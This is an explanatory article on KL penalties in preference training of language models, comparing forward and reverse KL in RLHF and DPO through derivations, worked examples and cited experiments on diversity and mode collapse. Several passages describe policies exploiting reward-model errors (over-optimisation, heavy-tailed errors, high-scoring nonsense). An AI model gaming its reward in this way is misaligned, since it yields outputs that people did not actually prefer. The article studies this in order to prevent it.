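# KL penalties in preference training: forward or reverse, per token or per sequence, and on which outputs

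## What is a KL penalty, and where can it be put?

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers that people prefer. It starts from a model that already writes fluently, and most methods include a term that keeps the trained model close to the starting model. This term is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which subtracts from the training objective an amount that grows as the two models' output distributions become more different. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced this measure of difference between probability distributions in 1951.

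### Probabilities and divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A hundred-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The model in training, seen as a distribution over responses, is called the policy, π_θ, where θ denotes the adjustable weights. The frozen model is called the reference policy, π_ref, and is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an earlier stage of training on good example answers.

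For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so there are two possible penalties. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's outputs, while forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference model's outputs.

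Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.99 on A and 0.01 on B. With natural logarithms:

reverse KL = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

forward KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

Forward KL is larger because half the weight in its average is on B, the answer that the policy now rarely produces. If the policy's probability of B falls further, to one in a million, forward KL rises to about 6.2, and it has no upper limit. Reverse KL rises toward a limit of 0.693, because B hardly counts in an average over the policy's own answers. If the roles are swapped, so that the reference has 0.99 and 0.01 and the policy has 0.5 and 0.5, the two values swap as well. Reverse KL is then larger, because the policy often produces an answer to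 which the reference gives low probability.

Textbooks summarize this asymmetry by calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these labels do not necessarily apply to a penalty that competes with a reward.

### The RLHF objective

The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After supervised fine-tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give each response a score r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly. With the penalty, the objective is to maximise

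E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

where E is an average over prompts from a dataset and over responses that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The policy needs a penalty because the reward model's scores are reliable mainly on text resembling the limited set of comparisons it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for the penalty, along with keeping outputs varied. Without a penalty, training can find responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists signs of this over-optimisation: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

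The other purpose is to protect abilities that the model already has. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which, across several kinds of training, the loss of performance on earlier tasks tracked the forward KL divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show how much forgetting a given penalty would prevent. When training InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the objective to repair losses on public language benchmarks, which suggests that the penalty may not be enough by itself.

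The penalty also doesn't fix every fault in a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then get a very large reward from these errors while staying close to the reference on average.

β sets how much reward a response loses per unit of log-ratio between the policy and the reference. At β = 0.1, a response that is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference (a log-ratio of 10) loses one unit of reward. At β = 0.001, it loses a hundredth of a unit. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting in reinforcement learning. These values are hard to compare across projects because reward models do not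 share a scale. The first RLHF work on language models avoided this problem by fixing a target for the KL instead of fixing β. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that a controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update.

A small constant β later replaced the controller, and some recent recipes have no penalty. Omitting it is most common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and there is no fitted reward model to exploit. Lambert reports that the developers of the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 language models dropped the penalty in 2026. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. In RLHF itself, the reverse KL penalty was still the most popular form of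 regularisation in 2026.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w that a person preferred, and a rejected response y_l.

To connect such choices with rewards, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l as

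p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation depends on this property.

Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt and write out the KL term. The policy π should maximise the average, over its own responses, of

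r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it:

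π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

We now minimise KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x) over π. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimal policy.

Knowing this formula does not yet help much, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to compute. The trick in DPO is to solve the formula for the reward:

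r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains contains only the optimal policy and the reference. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown π⋆, and fitting it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, gives the DPO loss:

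L_DPO = −E log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The quantity β log(π_θ / π_ref) is the response's implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

This loss has no separate KL term. The reference model appears only in the log-ratios, which training evaluates only on the two stored responses. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, a difference of 5. If the chosen response instead falls by 5 and the rejected one by 10, the difference is still 5 and the loss is the same, but the policy has moved probability away from both responses to something outside the dataset. The RLHF penalty, by contrast, is an average over whatever the policy generates.

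The equivalence between the two methods also assumes that π can be any distribution, whereas a real network may be unable to represent π⋆. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO and reinforcement learning can then reach different policies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two share an optimum only under a condition that can fail. When it fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum.

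### Four choices inside the penalty

"Add a KL penalty" thus leaves a good deal unspecified. Four choices matter most, and a paper may make some of them without comment.

One choice is the direction of the KL. Most practical implementations use reverse KL, as *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes, partly because reinforcement learning already generates responses from the policy and reverse KL is an average over those responses. Forward KL needs responses from the reference, which makes it easier to use when training on a fixed dataset. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adopts it for that reason. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives versions of the DPO loss for forward KL and several other divergences.

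Another choice is whether the penalty works per token or per sequence. Sequence-level KL compares the two models' distributions over complete responses. Token-level KL compares their distributions over the next token after a given prefix. Sequence-level reverse KL equals the sum of the token-level reverse KLs along a response, averaged over responses that the policy writes. Adding up token-level KLs along a stored answer from another source instead gives the sequential KL of that answer, which is a different quantity from sequence-level KL. Even on the policy's own text, the gradients can differ, because changing an early token's probability changes which later prefixes occur. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports implementations that ignore this effect and so compute only part of the gradient.

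The penalty can act on the chosen responses, the rejected responses, or sampled outputs, which a model generates during training. A penalty on chosen responses restrains the policy on text that people liked, but does little to restrain what the policy generates on its own. A penalty on sampled outputs does this directly, but generating them takes computing time that DPO was designed to save.

Finally, the penalty can go in the reward or the loss. In classic RLHF, the training code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward and treats the result as a plain number to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that each token usually carries its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled response against others for the same prompt, instead adds an estimate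 of the KL to the loss and differentiates it. Tang and Munos show that differentiating an estimate of the KL generally does not give the gradient of the KL. This mistake can even switch the penalty between forward and reverse KL. Citing their work, GX-Chen and colleagues remark that GRPO may have estimated forward KL when its designers meant to use reverse KL.

### What "forward" and "reverse" refer to

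Authors use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. For instance, online notes on *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* call KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) the "reverse" KL because it is the opposite of the KL intended there. Formulas can also mislead. Lambert had to clarify a lecture slide on training a student model from a teacher, where the teacher's log-probability minus the student's looks like a forward KL. Because the samples come from the student, this difference averages to the negative of the reverse KL. It is safer to identify the direction by which model generates the samples than by the order of symbols in the formula.

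The terms "forward" and "reverse" are also ambiguous unless the target distribution is named. The derivation above turned a reverse KL penalty towards π_ref into a reverse KL towards the optimal policy π⋆. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO in effect minimises the forward KL towards π⋆, KL(π⋆ ‖ π_θ). DPO can therefore correctly be called a reverse KL method when the target is π_ref and a forward KL method when it is π⋆. From here on, "forward KL" means KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) and "reverse KL" means KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), whatever a cited paper calls them, unless the text names a different target.

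### What the penalty is supposed to protect

Four more terms describe the effects researchers look for. Entropy measures how spread out a model's output probabilities are; in the two-answer example, it falls from 0.69 for the reference to 0.06 for the policy. Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few kinds of output even though others are as good. This happened in the two-answer example if B was as good an answer as A. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually report it as expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two. Refusal retention is how far a model still declines harmful requests after further training.

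## What does each direction of KL ask the model to become?

Reverse KL is commonly believed to be "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". A mode is a region of high probability, such as one of several good ways to answer a question. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), a paper on training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", gives a typical account of the difference. Under reverse KL the student concentrates on one likely mode of the teacher and ignores the others, while under forward KL it is trained to match everything the teacher might produce. If this were also true in preference training, switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL would make a model less repetitive.

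The usual belief about the two directions of KL mostly doesn't apply to preference training. It is about the distance between a model and a target the model cannot fit, whereas the penalty in preference training measures the distance to the reference model, which is not the target.

### Where the intuition comes from

The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability in the gap between the humps, where the target has almost none, so the best fit sits on one hump. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing a hump, so the best fit stretches over both and wastes some probability on the gap.

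*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves an exact result for reverse KL when the target is a mixture of components that don't overlap and the model has to pick one component and reproduce it. Picking a component of weight w gives a reverse KL of −log w. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reverse KL is 0.51 for the heavier component and 0.92 for the lighter one, so minimizing it selects the heavier component, and the model produces nothing from the lighter one. Forward KL is infinite for both choices, because each gives zero probability to some outputs that the target produces.

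The paper concludes from this that reverse KL "never penalizes the absence of uncovered modes", which is too strong, because the 0.51 is exactly the penalty for leaving out the lighter component. A model that could mix the two components would be able to reproduce the target and bring the reverse KL to zero, so the collapse comes from restricting the model to one component. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a two-humped target with two kinds of distribution. A bell curve behaves as the labels predict, but a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for every output can match the target under either direction.

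Language models are closer to the flexible case, since a next-token distribution can have any number of peaks, but they are not perfectly flexible. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that when a student is already close to its teacher, the gradients of forward and reverse KL are the same to first order. The direction can matter only if the student starts far from the teacher or cannot match it.

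Zucchet and Linderman then trained a toy language model, a single layer that had to learn a next-token distribution for each context. When there were few enough contexts for the layer to fit them all, the student's entropy was almost the same under both directions. When there were too many to fit, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher, and they prove that at convergence this excess equals the remaining forward KL. Reverse KL usually left the student with less entropy, as the label "mode-seeking" suggests, but it also left the student with more entropy than the teacher when there were very many contexts or the teacher's distributions were very spread out. They did not see this reversal on average in real language models. Even so, the familiar labels are only a rough guide to distillation, which lacks the added complication of a reward.

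### The penalty and the target

The target in preference training is the policy π⋆ that best balances reward and penalty. Unlike the teacher in distillation, the reference is not itself the target, because a policy that matched it exactly would have learned nothing from the reward. With a reverse KL penalty, training in effect minimises the reverse KL to π⋆. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, states more generally that the choice of penalty affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

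A model can therefore lose diversity because its target is narrow or because training fits a broad target badly, and researchers disagree about which matters more. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to poor fit, arguing that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a mode-seeking reverse KL and so neglects parts of its target. They instead build the target explicitly, by discarding a model's wrong answers while preserving the relative probabilities of its right ones, and then approximate it with a divergence they can adjust between forward and reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the target, arguing that even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would often produce a narrow model because the objective specifies one.

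### The two optimal policies

The reverse KL target is the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO. For a fixed prompt, with R(y) as the reward of response y, it is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, and exp(R/β) acts as the likelihood, the evidence for each response.

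The forward KL target needs its own derivation. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Forward KL depends on π only through the term −Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), whose derivative with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y)/π(y). The condition is therefore

R(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y) = Λ

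for some constant Λ, so that

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

Λ has to be larger than the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative or infinite. As Λ increases from just above that reward, the sum of the probabilities falls from far more than one to almost zero, so exactly one value of Λ makes them sum to one. There is no general formula for that value, but multiplying through by Λ − R(y) and summing over responses shows that it equals β plus the average reward of the optimal policy.

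*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the same pair of solutions. Both are special cases of a result in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. For a class of divergences, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the response only through its reward. This factor grows exponentially with reward under reverse KL, while under forward KL it is inversely proportional to the distance between the reward and Λ.

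### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, so the most likely response is the worst and the other two are equally good.

At β = 0.5, reverse KL multiplies the probability of each good response by e², or 7.39. This gives weights of 0.70, 1.85 and 0.37, and dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13. For forward KL, Λ is about 1.211. The first response gets 0.35/1.211, or 0.29, and the others get 0.125/0.211 and 0.025/0.211, or 0.59 and 0.12. The table also gives the results for a penalty ten times weaker.

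| Response | Reference | Reward | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.05 | Forward KL, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.034 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.05 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The second response is five times as likely as the third in the reference, and it stays five times as likely under both directions and at both values of β, because responses with equal rewards have their reference probabilities multiplied by equal factors. Covering the reference's outputs therefore does not mean making them equally likely. If a model produces one correct proof much more often than another, neither penalty raises the rarer proof's probability relative to the more common one, and weakening the penalty doesn't change this.

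The two directions do differ in how much probability they leave on the bad response. At β = 0.05, it appears about once in 29 samples under forward KL and about once in 200 million under reverse KL. As β shrinks, its probability falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, its probability would be about 0.0007 under forward KL and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ under reverse KL.

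These numbers also weaken a common defence of the reverse KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimal policy gives every possible output a nonzero probability. That is true, but a response with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ will almost never be sampled.

The extra probability that forward KL leaves on a low-scoring response is useful if the reward model undervalues that response, as it might an honest admission of uncertainty. But the response might equally be an insult, and a 3.4% chance of an insult is a serious fault. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports unwelcome extra probability in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where switching to forward KL often puts probability on regions unrelated to the reward and brings little improvement in pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves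 in a single attempt.

However, comparing the directions at the same β exaggerates the difference between them. When there are only two reward levels, the choice of penalty affects only the total probability of the good responses. Every forward KL optimum is then also a reverse KL optimum for some other β. In the example, forward KL at β = 0.05 gives exactly the same policy as reverse KL at β ≈ 0.24. In a task with right and wrong answers, one could therefore in principle get the forward KL result by increasing β in the usual reverse KL penalty.

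The two directions have different optimal policies, even if β is tuned separately for each, once there are three or more reward levels, as there nearly always are with a reward model. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Forward KL at β = 0.05 gives the best response a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest between the middle and worst responses at about 2 to 1. Reverse KL also gives the best response 0.95 if β is about 0.17, but divides the rest at about 20 to 1. Forward KL therefore separates the best response from the others, but distinguishes much less sharply among those others than reverse KL does.

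The other difference concerns outputs that the reference almost never produces. Suppose the original three responses are joined by a piece of nonsense that has a reference probability of one in a billion and that the reward model wrongly scores at 2. At β = 0.5, reverse KL gives the nonsense a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while forward KL gives it 0.67. Forward KL penalizes the policy for dropping the reference's outputs but hardly at all for adding new ones, so once the policy has kept enough of the old responses, it can put the remaining probability wherever the reward is highest. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the extreme case, in which the forward KL optimum puts probability on outputs that the reference could never produce. RLHF added the penalty to keep the policy away from outputs like this nonsense, and at moderate strengths reverse KL does so but forward KL does not. At β = 0.05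 both fail, with reverse KL giving the nonsense 0.62 and forward KL giving it 0.97.

### Why a forward penalty is not a forward KL fit

With a reverse KL penalty, each gradient step on the penalised reward also reduces the reverse KL to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the corresponding claim for forward KL is false.

Fitting a policy to a fixed target by forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from that target: each step raises the log-probability of what the target produces. Methods such as STaR and RAFT, which generate many answers and fine-tune on the high-scoring ones, come close to this. The gradient of the forward-penalised reward looks similar at first. Written as an average over samples from the reference, it is

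E[ ( R(y) π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) + β ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives this form for a penalty towards an earlier copy of the policy, and the algebra is the same for a fixed reference. Each sample gets a weight, as in fine-tuning on a weighted dataset, but the weight depends on π_θ, the policy being trained, so it changes as the policy learns.

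With nonnegative rewards, the gradient at any moment points towards a target distribution proportional to R(y)π_θ(y) + βπ_ref(y). For the three responses, with β = 0.5, the target is 0.44, 0.47 and 0.09 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. As the policy shifts towards the good responses, the target does too, until both equal 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12. No fixed target would produce the same gradients throughout training, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

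Results about forward KL fitting therefore don't automatically apply to a forward KL penalty. For example, Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward KL raises entropy above the teacher's, but their theorem assumes a fixed teacher. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the forward-penalised target may not be mass-covering. Their warning is relevant to GRPO because its KL estimator has the gradient of forward KL, as Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient*.

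### How a weak penalty makes the target narrow

For the more common reverse KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues work out how narrow the target is by comparing two responses at a time. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

log( π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

The first term is the reference's preference between the two responses, and the second is the difference in reward, magnified by 1/β.

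With reverse KL, a small β turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1, which could easily be noise in a reward model. At β = 0.001, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a ratio that GX-Chen and colleagues give as 2.6 × 10⁴³, so the target puts almost all its probability on that response. With forward KL, the ratio would be about 200 if these were the only two responses. The lower-scoring one would still get only half a percent of the probability, so switching to forward KL would not make the model noticeably more varied.

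When one response has a higher reward but the other is more likely under the reference, β determines which one the policy favors. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a small simulated policy over 100 tokens. One good mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the lower-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.15, and the higher-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.10.

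Under the formula, both modes keep a substantial share of the probability near the switching point. The better mode is about 0.8 times as likely as the other at β = 0.15, about 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10, and around ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01. So a reverse KL penalty can have a target with several modes, but only within a narrow range of β that depends on the rewards and the reference. A real task contains thousands of prompts, each with its own range, and training normally uses one β for all of them.

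### When the answers are equally good

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the formula predicts that training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already produced more often.

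The formula explains why training never evened out the answers, but not why most runs ended up giving only one. The optimal policy should keep the original ratio between 1 and 2. Most runs settled on 1, so a few presumably settled on 2, which would never be the more likely answer under the optimal policy. Something in the training process must have pushed these models past their target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a plausible mechanism. They study a policy that maximises the average reward by following its gradient continuously. If p is the probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward, then the log-ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

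p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Two equally rewarded outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p, so its lead grows. In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.3 at the start, and both good responses have an advantage of 0.7. The log-ratio of their probabilities therefore starts growing at a rate of 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.14. If chance puts the rarer outcome ahead early on, its lead grows in the same way.

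Sinha and colleagues say that this leads to collapse with or without KL regularisation. That claim goes further than their equation, which leaves the penalty out. A reverse KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference's, and with exact gradients and enough time it would restore it. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink to zero. But at a small β the pull is weak, and real training is noisy and stops early. A policy can therefore end up much narrower than the distribution its objective specifies, which gives Kruszewski and colleagues a point against the view that the target explains everything.

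### Changing the reward instead of the direction

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to leave the penalty alone and alter the rewards so that the target is broad. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled responses:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, take the one that the reference finds most likely as the anchor, z.
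3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards as they are.

Rare good responses get a bonus that exactly offsets their low reference probability. In the three-response example, the second response is the anchor and the third gets a reward of 1 + β log 5, which is 1.08 at β = 0.05. The optimal policy under reverse KL then gives the two good responses 0.5 each, instead of 0.83 and 0.17. MARA doesn't need a separate measure of how different two responses are, but it treats every response above the threshold τ as equally desirable, so setting τ too low would promote mediocre answers.

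The bonus is derived from the reverse KL formula and guarantees equal shares only under reverse KL. With the same rewards, the forward KL formula gives the third response a share of about 0.82 and the second about 0.15, so the bonus overcorrects and favours the rare answer. But GX-Chen and colleagues report roughly equal shares under both directions in their simulations, and they use MARA with both in their experiments. The derivation does not explain why the forward version would work well in practice.

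SAGE, a related method from Lee and colleagues, multiplies the reference π_ref(y) by a "guide function" q(y). Under reverse KL, this has the same effect on the optimum as adding β log q(y) to the reward. MARA gives its bonus only to responses that are good according to the reward, whereas SAGE bases its bonus on signals such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which do not require knowing whether the answer is right. Lee and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, SAGE improved both pass@1 and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

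When the task was to generate 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. A harder test used language models that write chemical formulas for possible drugs, with a limit of 10,000 reward evaluations. On one of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 distinct molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard method. But MARA's molecules were spread over less of the chemical space, scoring 59 on a measure of how many structurally separate groups they covered, compared with 67 for REINVENT.

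In the experiment closest to ordinary preference training, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its responses. They then generated ten responses to each open-ended test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a similar reinforcement learning method. They built MARA on RLOO. The margins are standard errors.

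| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.413 ± 0.015 | 0.220 ± 0.009 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 0.497 ± 0.014 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 0.514 ± 0.014 | 0.192 ± 0.008 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 0.186 ± 0.008 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
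| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 0.568 ± 0.012 | 0.193 ± 0.009 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

Both versions of MARA had higher test rewards and more varied wording than the baselines. The forward KL version also gave more distinct answers, by about two standard errors over RLOO, while the reverse KL version's advantage on that measure is well within the noise. Semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of responses, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 in every trained model, and MARA with reverse KL had the lowest score. A target that spreads probability evenly over good responses can still spread it over many wordings of the same idea, because the formula counts responses without measuring how much they differ.

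## What happens when DPO uses forward KL instead of reverse KL?

In the derivation of DPO, the normalising constant Z(x) cancels under a reverse KL penalty. In 2023 Wang and colleagues showed that a similar cancellation happens for forward KL and several other divergences, and called the general method f-DPO. In their main experiment, forward KL gave more varied responses than reverse KL, but the model hardly learned which responses people prefer. The shape of the forward KL loss probably explains the weak learning, because at the usual β a pair of responses almost stops contributing to training once the model has moved only slightly.

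### A family of divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each output. Write u(y) = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for this ratio, and choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference's outputs:

D_f(π_θ, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) f( u(y) )

Choosing f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL. The extra factor u in reverse KL turns an average over the reference's outputs into an average over the policy's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from an equal mixture of the two, so it treats them symmetrically. The α-divergences range from reverse KL (α = 0) to forward KL (α = 1).

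Earlier in 2023, in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues fixed a target distribution, such as the RLHF optimum π⋆, and varied the f-divergence between the policy and that target. Wang and colleagues instead varied the divergence in the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference, which changes the target itself.

Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on tasks such as writing with positive sentiment, including a given word, or mentioning women as often as men. Reverse KL generally gave higher task scores and lower diversity than forward KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence fell between them and gave among the best trade-offs in every experiment. This ordering held on the sentiment task for models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

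When the task was to include a given word, training with forward KL also left the policy further from the target than training with the other divergences, even when forward KL was the measure. Go and colleagues suspect noisy gradients, because forward KL weights each sample by the target's probability divided by the policy's, and a few samples can have enormous weights. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the others. A similar ratio, with the policy's probability in the denominator, appears in f-DPO.

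### Why the constant still cancels

The condition that gave the forward KL optimum extends to any f-divergence. For a single prompt, every response satisfies

r(y) = β f′( u(y) ) + λ − μ(y)

where f′ is the derivative of f and λ is the constant written as Λ in the forward KL case. The term μ(y) is new. It comes from the requirement that no probability be negative, and it is zero unless response y has a probability of exactly zero.

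The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so λ cancels, but the μ terms might not, because they can differ between responses. Wang and colleagues remove them by requiring that f′ be invertible and that 0 lie outside its domain. In the cases that qualify, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Near zero probability, lowering a response's probability further would then increase the penalty faster than any finite reward could offset, so no response ends up with zero probability and every μ(y) is zero. The implicit reward is β f′(u), plus a constant that cancels.

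| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f′(u) as u → 0 | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α)) / α | −∞ | Yes |
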